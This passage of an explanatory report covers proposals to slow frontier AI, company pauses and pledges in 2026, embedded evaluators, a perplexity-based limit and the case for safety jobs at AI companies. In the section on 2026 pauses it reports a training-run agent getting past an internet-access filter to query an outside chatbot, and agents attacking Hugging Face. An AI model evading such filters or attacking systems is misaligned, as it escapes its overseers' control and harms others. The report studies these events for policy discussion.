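Belrose's objection about frontier models was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that a slowdown made little sense then, and compares alignment research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Current models can also do some of the research. But if the faults that matter most appear only in much more capable systems, studying today's models won't reveal them, and Belrose's objection still holds for research on those faults.

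How much restraint someone should want also depends on how hard alignment is. Confident experts disagree widely about that, so the forum post *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* suggests both slowing down and working on alignment, partly because people calling for a halt and people calling for more research otherwise cancel out each other's public messages. A reader replied that difficulty isn't the only consideration, since someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely might still want governments to end the race, while someone who thinks it likely might expect governments to make things worse.

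### What a pause has to contain

Suppose AGI is four years away and researchers need six more years to find a working alignment method. A two-year pause gives them enough time if they keep working through it. If nobody works on alignment during the pause, researchers will have done only four of the six years of work when AGI arrives, and the catastrophe comes two years later than it would have. Those extra years of life are worth something, and governments might use them to prepare, but unless the pause is permanent, the system that follows is still unaligned.

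A pause matters for how long it delays dangerous AI, which can differ greatly from how long the pause lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a six-week delay to one pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) The effect is small because the company's other research and development continues.

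A waiting period instead forbids a company to use a new model to build its successors until some time has passed. If every model has to wait, the delays add up. Lifland considers a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement. He projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. With a 14-day wait, he projects delays of about two weeks for the first and four weeks for the second. He stresses that these figures are medians from very wide ranges.

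Under the square-root formula, two extra months are worth about as much as 85 more researchers if 1,000 people have four years left, and about 360 more if they have one year. The six-week pretraining delay is worth three or four more researchers over four years. These comparisons assume that everyone works on alignment the whole time, including any extra time.

A pause also needs a trigger. If it starts on a fixed date, it may come before researchers have anything useful to study. Developers can instead agree to stop when a model reaches a certain capability, when an accident happens, or when nobody can make a convincing safety case. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. He expects disputes over whether a particular model is too risky, because the science of assessing risk is immature.

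Somebody then has to check compliance. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors can look for it. They would find it much harder to detect a few researchers improving an algorithm, or to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Inspectors don't have to catch every cheater for an agreement among rivals to work. In the milder case of the two-developer table, a 40% chance of detection would be enough, but detection would be useless once the cheater had finished its AGI.

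### Pledges and pauses in 2026

By December 2026, companies and governments had made several commitments that bear on the pace of AI. (The voluntary White House accord concerns each company's own controls.)

| Commitment | Who made it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic | Dropped in February |
| Pause in training the most capable models | OpenAI | Began in September, by its own account |
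| Delay to pretraining of at least six weeks | Anthropic | Announced, with a start in January |
| 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next | Anthropic | Announced as an experiment |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI | METR staff working at Anthropic since October |
| Common limit on capability | Nobody | Proposed by OpenAI |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | The United States and China | Agreed in September, still being set up in November |

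Every pause in the table was one company's own decision.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic tied more dangerous models to stronger safeguards and pledged to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is much like the leader's behavior in *Racing to the precipice*, which takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic changed its pledge openly, so outsiders can't say the company broke it. But a pledge gives rivals little reassurance if the company can rewrite it when it becomes a burden.

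OpenAI's two-week pause in August followed the attack on Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and later said this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit. It complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies followed comparable standards. The pause had a clear trigger and OpenAI used it for safety and security work, but OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough.

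Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks in August. On 30 November it announced the pretraining delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, argues that outsiders can't verify this delay because they never saw the original November date and won't see the run begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in its prospectus of 26 October. Tech Trenches thinks Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

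The same post questions whether the delay was much of a sacrifice. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. Some of that rise probably came from index funds that had to buy the stock. Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice when it held Mythos back from February to June. Amodei says the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so.

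These episodes show that companies will slow down on their own for weeks or months, at least after an accident, but not that they would do so for years while a rival caught up.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: companies would admit permanent outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said he had changed his position because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers within 6 to 12 months.

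He said companies should use the time to align and safeguard their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists better testing, research on what happens inside models, and "operational excellence". The plan doesn't specify how much progress on any of these would justify speeding up again.

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Without government help, the companies face legal as well as strategic problems. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to do.

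In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the benefits of powerful AI, believes people can build it safely, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He proposes a law that would impose waiting periods, initially of 60 to 90 days, and let the government block training as well as releases. The waiting periods are meant to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.

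Lifland doubts that this would be enough. He thinks making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't provide enough time. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. His plan is less drastic than MIRI's call for a worldwide halt, because it allows development to resume if negotiations fail.

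In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, Amodei's objection to a pause is about verification and rivals. Otherwise, he objects to losing the benefits of AI and thinks the remaining risk is acceptable, so better verification can't change his mind.

### Evaluators inside the companies

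Agreements among companies depend on someone being able to see what each company is doing. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step in making any commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic has partly taken this step. In October, it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which reviews the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in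 Anthropic's risk report, needs approval to publish.

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. This conflict is hard to avoid, since how a company trains a model is both commercially valuable and relevant to the model's risks. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the commitment was excellent, but says neither company is giving the full employee-like access it promised.

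METR's staff may now be able to check some of what Tech Trenches says nobody can check. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, the company can use its new model for alignment and security work but not for making future models more capable. Somebody has to decide whether an experiment counts as permitted work, and an evaluator who sees internal systems could at least dispute Anthropic's answer. But six people at one company can't tell OpenAI's managers whether Google or a Chinese developer is following the same rule. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators whom the others trust for that to be possible.

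### A limit based on predicting text

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure for such a common rule in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI publishes its logarithm, which fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, the average probability (geometric mean) that a model gives the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in a range where this probability is about 50%.

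The limit would combine this score with other measurements. Pachocki considers this urgent because AI might rapidly improve pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

A limit that holds until monitoring improves sets conditions for starting and ending a pause, which most earlier proposals lacked. But the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki also set no first limit or date. OpenAI's leaders backed the idea again on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they still gave governments no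 specific role and didn't say what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

The measure has problems too. Companies train on different data, test on different text and split it into tokens differently. Measuring errors per character would correct for the different tokens, and a neutral body could test every model on the same secret text. Progress that perplexity doesn't capture is a harder problem. Pachocki admits that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025.

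Nobody knows which score is dangerous. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A limit based on a score might therefore take effect only after a model has gained the ability the limit was supposed to prevent.

OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its scores would show competitors more clearly where it stands. *Racing to the precipice* argues that this kind of information raises the risk, because a rival that sees it is only slightly behind may cut back on safety to catch up. Publishing makes more sense as part of an agreement, where the scores would show whether everyone was staying within the limit. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but no other company is known to have accepted a limit based on it.

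### Washington and Beijing

Even a limit that every American company accepted wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that when Trump and Xi met in September, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. They also agreed to a channel for reporting incidents. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

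Even with domestic reporting duties, the two governments would have to agree on which incidents to share, as Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be about as much as the current relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

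In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had begun the dialogue and were establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If that happens, officials on both sides may learn to recognise the same dangers, which they would need to do before agreeing on a limit. The arrangement doesn't limit anyone's training, so neither side has yet made a commitment on training that it could break or the other could verify.

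Amodei wants cooperation with China, but he also wants tighter chip restrictions and stronger protection against the theft of models, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. According to Alberto, China's *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. *Racing to the precipice* suggests why cooperation and restrictions can conflict. If restrictions increased the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity stayed at 0.6, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67. If the restrictions also raised enmity to 1, the safety level would instead fall to 0.4.

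## Does a safety job at an AI company reduce risk or add to it?

Every pause by an AI company in 2026 was that company's own decision, so it mattered who worked there. Supporters of talent placement want more of the employees to be people who worry about catastrophe. Critics reply that a company racing towards AGI will use whoever joins it to get there faster, and that its safety team mainly makes the race look respectable.

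80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives "It's complicated" as its official recommendation, largely because the answer depends so much on the job.

### Four kinds of job

| Job | How it could reduce risk | How it could add to risk | 80,000 Hours' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Better methods, tested on the newest models | Makes models easier to sell | Among the best jobs for people who suit it |
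| Security and policy | Protects models from thieves, shapes the company's safety rules | Policy staff may seek laws that suit the company | Also among the best, with a warning about conflicts of interest |
| General engineering and business | Helps a responsible company succeed | Helps any company move faster | Avoid, unless you trust the company's leaders and structure |
| Making models more capable | Skills and standing for later safety work | Brings AGI closer | Usually avoid, with the same exception |

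Security is the least disputed of these jobs. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft does good no matter how irresponsible the company is, while a job in communications does good only if the company deserves the publicity. Policy work is harder to judge because the company is helping to write rules for itself, as Anthropic did with its draft federal bill.

An engineer who keeps an AI company's billing system running helps fund its dangerous research, even if she does none of it herself. 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is to avoid work where "a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to transform society. It allows exceptions when a job's benefits outweigh the speed-up.

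In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that training larger models sped up the arrival of such AI more than any work done after pretraining, such as fine-tuning or building applications. That distinction is less useful now, because companies have since made models much more capable by teaching them to reason, which they do after pretraining. An engineer who works on "post-training" may therefore be speeding up AI development as much as anyone.

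Someone who applies for a safety job may also end up doing different work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles, and it warns employees to notice if their work changes after they join.

### How firm the advice is

80,000 Hours based its review on three surveys of people it considers experts. In one, published as *Anonymous advice*, it asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities, and eleven answered. One thought such work mainly hastens the destruction of everything, and is acceptable only if done in secret by teams able to refrain from releasing a dangerous system. Another thought the skills a junior employee gains would probably do more good than her contribution to capabilities would do harm. A third thought the considerations on both sides were about equally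 strong and advised against confidence in any answer. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew disagreed, so the answers don't show how common each view is.

80,000 Hours made its advice more cautious in August 2024. In its 2023 summary, it wrote that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk, and in the new one it changed "many" to "some". Koehler (2024) explains in a forum post that events in the intervening year had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs. These included the fight over control of OpenAI and the departure of several of its senior safety staff.

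In early September 2026, the review on 80,000 Hours' website was still the 2024 text, so it takes no account of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, or of the attack on Hugging Face. The job board is a better guide to the organisation's current practice. In August 2026, the board listed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, with a note that it included only jobs in safety, policy and security. The month before, 80,000 Hours had announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change.

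80,000 Hours itself discloses that it isn't a neutral judge. Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### What people can do from inside

Safety researchers at a frontier company can experiment on models that outsiders can't reach, use more computing power, and ask the people who trained a model how they did it. Evaluators such as METR's staff at Anthropic now have part of this access, but their job is to assess risk, not to change how the company trains its models.

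One critic tells every software engineer who asks him never to work at a frontier company. He accepts that these companies have produced landmark safety research, but he expects them to use any finding that could also make models more capable to do so. He also warns that researchers may be forbidden to take what they learn elsewhere.

A safeguard does more good if other companies copy it. Karnofsky, who has worked at Anthropic since 2025, told Wiblin that year that a company can develop precautions cheap enough for its competitors to adopt. He said a company can also attract recruits by being responsible, which pushes competitors to become more responsible, and can tell the world what its models do. He thinks a company has to be at the frontier to do these things well.

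Karnofsky's model is a campaign for farm animals that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded while he ran the organisation. Campaigners asked grocers and restaurant chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters could be enough to get a pledge, because the change was cheap and the protests brought bad publicity. Karnofsky thinks perhaps half or more of the pledges have been kept, and considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. Somebody first had to work out a standard that was cheap for companies and still helped the hens, and he sees similar work to do in AI. He also says risk can't become really low without government.

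80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. But Anthropic itself has since dropped the promise to pause, which could have cost it far more than writing a policy did. This fits Karnofsky's view that cheap measures spread, and suggests that expensive ones need some other kind of pressure.

Employees can also support restraint. Joe Carlsmith points out that companies are well placed to publish evidence of danger and to support regulation, both of which make a slowdown easier. An employee can push the company to do these things, or object when it does the opposite. Another supporter of such jobs expects capabilities researchers to take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who worries about it.

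The critic who always says no doubts that a newcomer could slow a company down. He expects companies to keep the most important information for senior staff. A whistleblower can usually act only once, because the company will then keep her away from sensitive work, and she may wait too long for evidence that would convince outsiders. 80,000 Hours is nearly as doubtful. It calls influence over a company's culture a bonus that probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job.

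### Ten concerned people in a careless company

The case for taking a safety job may be strongest at companies that care least about AI risk. *Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical company in a hurry that pays lip service to AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, although ten of its employees do. Shlegeris thinks it "scarily plausible" that a leading company, or at least one of several companies with equally powerful AI, will be like this.

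The ten have little political capital. They can gather evidence of danger, do alignment research and install safeguards, as long as letting them continue is easier for the company than firing them. Their safeguards therefore have to require few resources and barely disrupt anyone else's work. People outside the company can help by designing methods that a team this small could use. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially.

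Readers questioned how much computing power the ten would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's total. Ten people would be only 1% of the researchers at a company with about 1,000, but a colleague had argued for the higher figure because the team could often justify its projects on other grounds, such as advising the company. A reader with experience at Google would adjust down from 1%, to perhaps 0.3%, because the company would value the team's work less than other research. If the company spent $10 billion a year on computing (an invented figure), 3% would be $300 million and 0.3% would be $30 million. Another reader thought 3% would probably be more than OpenAI once promised its superalignment team and then failed to deliver.

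The reader from Google still thought 0.3% was enough for useful research. His main objection was that almost every useful safeguard disrupts other people's work, since even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. He later conceded that some monitoring of the company's own use of AI might be feasible. He also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much, and Shlegeris agreed that some of them would need unusual drive and political skill.

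A company could also shut the ten out. It might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it decides they cause trouble, or it might use AI to do most of its research and tell only a small trusted group about it. The scenario depends on the company being careless but fairly tolerant.

### Would somebody else do the work anyway?

The main argument against these jobs is that most jobs at a frontier company speed up the development of AI that nobody knows how to make safe, which leaves less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours calls this argument "very powerful". Safety researchers also speed up development when their work makes models more useful, though 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall.

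80,000 Hours finds several weaknesses in the common argument that, because so many people apply to AI companies, somebody else would do the work if an applicant refused. A job offer is evidence that the company expects the applicant to do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent, so another good applicant probably increases the total amount of work done. The effects of replacing one person with another are also hard to predict. If the applicant believes the work is harmful, there is a strong common-sense case for not doing it herself, even if someone else would.

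The effect of taking the job depends largely on what the runner-up does instead. In an invented example, the applicant would add 10 units to the company's capabilities and 4 to its safety, while the runner-up would add 9 and 1. If the runner-up leaves the industry when the applicant gets the job, her taking it adds only 1 unit of capability and 3 of safety to the industry's total. If he does the same work at a rival, her taking it adds all 10 units of capability and all 4 of safety.

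The argument that another engineer would have done the harm also reduces the good she can take credit for, since another safety researcher might have done that good. She can answer that she cares more about safety than the runner-up for the job does. That is plausible at a careless company, but less so for a safety job at Anthropic, where the runner-up probably cares too.

Other people argue that one employee is too small a part of the field to matter. An adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would increase that number by a six-thousandth, and the adviser thought that what the person learned would probably benefit safety by much more. 80,000 Hours finds some merit in this argument but is wary of it, because people could use it to excuse unethical work. The argument is also incomplete,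 because a six-thousandth of an enormous harm may still outweigh anything one person does for safety.

### A break-even calculation

In a 2025 exchange on the forum LessWrong, two people tried to compare the gain and the harm. An optimist suggested that frontier companies might have a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, and that one employee who raised it to 20.01% would have achieved something incredible. A sceptic replied that if she also made her company's models more capable, superintelligence would come sooner and alignment researchers at non-profits would have less time. The sceptic supposed that these researchers would have an 80% chance of success with enough time, and said the employee would do net harm if she lowered that chance by 0.0025 percentage points or more.

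The sceptic did not show the calculation, but the figure follows if success by either group is enough and the two chances are independent. Call the companies' chance C and the non-profits' chance N. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − N). Raising C helps only if the non-profits fail, which has a probability of 0.2, so raising C by 0.01 increases the overall chance by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Lowering N hurts only if the companies fail, which has a probability of 0.8, so lowering N by 0.002 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0025 cancels the gain.

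To express this as time, assume that the non-profits lose 10 percentage points (an invented figure) for each year sooner that superintelligence arrives. The table shows how much the employee can speed up its arrival before she does more harm than good.

| Companies' chance | Non-profits' chance | What success requires | Fall in non-profits' chance that cancels the gain | Equivalent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
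| 20% | 80% | Either group | 0.0025 points | 2.2 hours |
| 2% | 80% | Either group | 0.0020 points | 1.8 hours |
| 20% | 20% | Either group | 0.0100 points | 8.8 hours |
| 50% | 20% | Either group | 0.0160 points | 14 hours |
| 20% | 80% | Both groups | 0.0400 points | 35 hours |

The last row covers the case where non-profits find the method and a company has to apply it, so C is the chance that the company does. One supporter of safety jobs argued that outsiders' research is wasted unless somebody inside the company can use it. The critic who advises against all such jobs replied that if outsiders produced a flawless manual for alignment, the company's other engineers could probably follow it.

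One person could realistically bring superintelligence a few hours closer. If it is four years away, 10,000 people determine the pace of development, and progress is proportional to their number, one more person brings it about 3.5 hours closer. In the sceptic's case, an employee who speeds up capabilities that much does net harm, even though she also raises the companies' chance by 0.01 points. If only a tenth of her work speeds up capabilities, she brings superintelligence about 20 minutes closer and does net good. If the non-profits' chance were 20%, even the full 3.5 hours would be acceptable.

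The size of the safety gain matters just as much. If 1,000 employees together raised the companies' chance by 10 points, each would contribute 0.01 points. In the sceptic's case, a general engineer who contributes a tenth of that does net harm if she brings superintelligence more than 13 minutes closer. A salesperson who contributes nothing to safety can't do good on this calculation unless her company's success is itself good for the world.

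The sceptic's 80% is probably too high. It is the chance that non-profits eventually succeed, but the formula should use the chance that they succeed before a company builds superintelligence. A lower figure favours taking the job. But the company's own safety researchers also lose time when development speeds up, so the gain of 0.01 points must be net of that loss.

The optimist agreed that some probabilities would make the job harmful, but didn't find them realistic. He thought the sceptic was assuming that companies would fail at alignment while non-profits could succeed. The sceptic largely agreed, and said the companies were only pretending to try. The optimist expects successful alignment to look like ordinary machine-learning work, which companies are good at. If he is right, safety jobs at companies look good in almost any version of the calculation. The jobs look much worse if alignment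 needs theory that companies have no interest in.

### Would rivals slow down if the careful people left?

The calculation is about one employee, but critics also object to helping a company like Anthropic compete at all. They think the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma that everyone should refuse to join.

Karnofsky rejects the comparison. He told Wiblin that many people in AI wouldn't want to slow down even if everyone else did, because they either don't believe in the risks or accept them. If Anthropic announced that it was leaving the race, he expects rivals would say, "This is awesome!" because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire people who wanted to stay at the frontier. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries kept away from AI companies. He would welcome a slower pace, but thinks losing those people's safety work would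 make the result worse overall.

Events since he spoke in July 2025 partly contradict him. The heads of several rival companies have since supported Amodei's proposal to slow down together, so at least in public they now act like the players he said were missing. But they endorsed a slowdown that would apply to everyone, and nobody has tested how they would react if Anthropic left.

His argument also makes it harder to see why rivals would copy Anthropic's safeguards, since people who don't believe in the risk have no reason to give up much to reduce it. Karnofsky's answer is to keep the burden of the safeguards very low and to rely on recruits and public pressure for the rest. Rivals like these wouldn't make a large sacrifice, such as delaying a model for a year, just because Anthropic did.

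Karnofsky says he isn't a neutral party, given his marriage and his job. He also says this affected his choice of employer, because a non-profit's main advantage is its independence and nobody would have seen him as independent wherever he worked. He doesn't think everyone who works on AI safety should join Anthropic.

Some critics think even pure safety research at these companies does harm. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety researchers can't keep up as other engineers scale models and make them more complex. It also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help a company turn them into products, and that warnings about a dangerous ability may inspire colleagues to build it. The first claim, if true, also applies to safety researchers outside the companies. The other two depend on who learns of the results, so they are stronger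 objections to working inside a company.

### The terms on which Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He thought the job suited his background in philosophy and would matter more as AIs gained influence. He also wanted to see from the inside how a company develops frontier AI, after writing about it from a distance. One objection to the job, which he took seriously, is that an AI takeover is more likely to come from a model that disobeys its instructions than from one with badly written instructions.

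He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He says a wiser world wouldn't let any of these companies try at present. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. His reason is that he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He warns that anyone who tries this thought experiment should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

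He doesn't think the decision to join depends on that judgement. A new employee normally strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company is harmful by default. But her own work may push in a better direction, and he knows people whose safety work he considers right even at companies he trusts less.

**Reputation.** When someone known for worrying about AI joins a company, outsiders may conclude that the company is safe. Carlsmith published his disagreements with Anthropic partly to prevent this, and said he wouldn't feel obliged to defend the company. That helps people who read his explanation, but many will notice only where he works. Karnofsky hopes a good reputation will also attract recruits and push rivals to improve. Whether a company's reputation does good therefore depends on whether the company deserves it.

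**Changed views.** One expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours had noticed that people at these companies tend to think, or come to think, that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to wishful thinking and conformity. Another could imagine someone who joins to learn, befriends the researchers and ends up dismissing the risk without hearing any argument she would have accepted beforehand. Both advised spending time with people who worry about AI risk. Carlsmith plans to do so, but he won't promise that his colleagues will never change his mind, since they may have good arguments. Because he has already published his views, other people can at least see how far they change.

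**Pay.** A reader of Carlsmith's announcement estimated that Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, much of it in shares. An employee with $3 million in shares would lose $600,000 if the company took her advice to delay a model and its share price fell by 20%. Another reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares when his job might require him to say that a model was unsafe. He called the conflict of interest real, but wanted the money for donations, security and freedom in his later career. He decided to accept the shares for now, reconsider as he learned more, and arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave.

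An Anthropic employee in the same discussion was confident that his shares hardly affected his decisions. Others answered that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee also said that Anthropic adds $3 for every $1 of shares that relatively early staff donate, up to half of their holding. A $1 million donation then becomes $4 million for charity, so even a completely unselfish employee who plans to donate shares has a strong reason to want a high share price.

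A job at an AI company can limit what a safety researcher says in public. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees with financial loss unless they signed agreements not to criticise it. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish about his work there, but can otherwise write freely, including about AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also informally tells the communications staff what he plans to write about AI. He said that being unable to write as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. A well-known writer can probably get better terms than a junior engineer, and such terms don't remove the social pressure not to embarrass colleagues.

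Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, is also wary of any argument for working there that relies on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business.

### What the rest of the field loses

A person who joins a company is no longer available to a non-profit, a university or a government. Carlsmith recognised that Anthropic might already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could make them think alike and leave too much depending on one company. He was willing to add to the problem by joining because he thought his particular work would be much more useful at Anthropic than elsewhere.

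That is harder to claim for an ordinary safety researcher. Bloomberg's column counted 119 people in safety work at Anthropic. By the square-root formula, the eleventh member of a team adds more than three times as much as the 120th. Shlegeris exempts Anthropic from his argument about the ten insiders because many people there would already try to install reasonable safeguards. He thinks it might still be a good place to do research that other companies can use. But a worried applicant will usually prefer the company where she is needed least, because the one that needs her most is unpleasant to work for and may ignore her.

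People who advise against company jobs mostly recommend policy work or independent groups such as METR and Redwood. 80,000 Hours agrees that there are many more good jobs outside the companies than there used to be. It says government institutes struggle to recruit because they can't match company salaries, so a capable person who accepts lower pay may add more there.

Some people join a company to learn skills they can later use elsewhere. That plan works only if they have enough time and their next employer trusts them. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire people from a frontier company, especially if they still own its shares. The critic who always advises against these jobs adds that anyone able to get a research job at such a company can probably already do good research elsewhere.

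80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people already at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI of how to use them. One is about current employees who questioned the company's political activities, and the other two are about people who left.

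## What have safety-minded staff changed from inside AI companies?

Outsiders mostly hear about safety staff when they lose an argument. A researcher who persuades her managers to spend another month on testing usually can't say so publicly, but one who resigns can post about it the same day. So the public record can't show how often arguing from inside works, and it probably makes staying look less useful than it is. Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done without its safety staff, so any claim about what they prevented is a guess, though some episodes support better guesses than others.

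### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was then OpenAI's chief scientist. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, for use over four years. The team wanted the computing power for experiments on large models and for the automated alignment researcher it hoped to build.

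The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and the company's total was growing fast. As an invented example, if OpenAI had 100 units that summer and tripled its total every year, a team with a fixed 20 units would have had about 7% of the total in 2024, 2% in 2025 and less than 1% in 2026.

People familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that the team never came close to getting its share. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to new products. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members to other groups.

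Leike and Sutskever were senior, and OpenAI had publicly promised their team computing power, but no outsider could check how the company allocated it. The team published research on supervising strong models with weaker ones, the problem AI agents worked on in 2026. Somebody would probably have studied it anyway, though perhaps later. The team seems to have had little effect on OpenAI's priorities. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, and former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized".

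Leike went to Anthropic, where he could continue similar work. Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary when researchers avoid employers they consider reckless. A company that loses people this way has a commercial reason to take safety more seriously, or at least to look as if it does. But the people who leave also strengthen a competitor.

### The agreements not to criticise OpenAI

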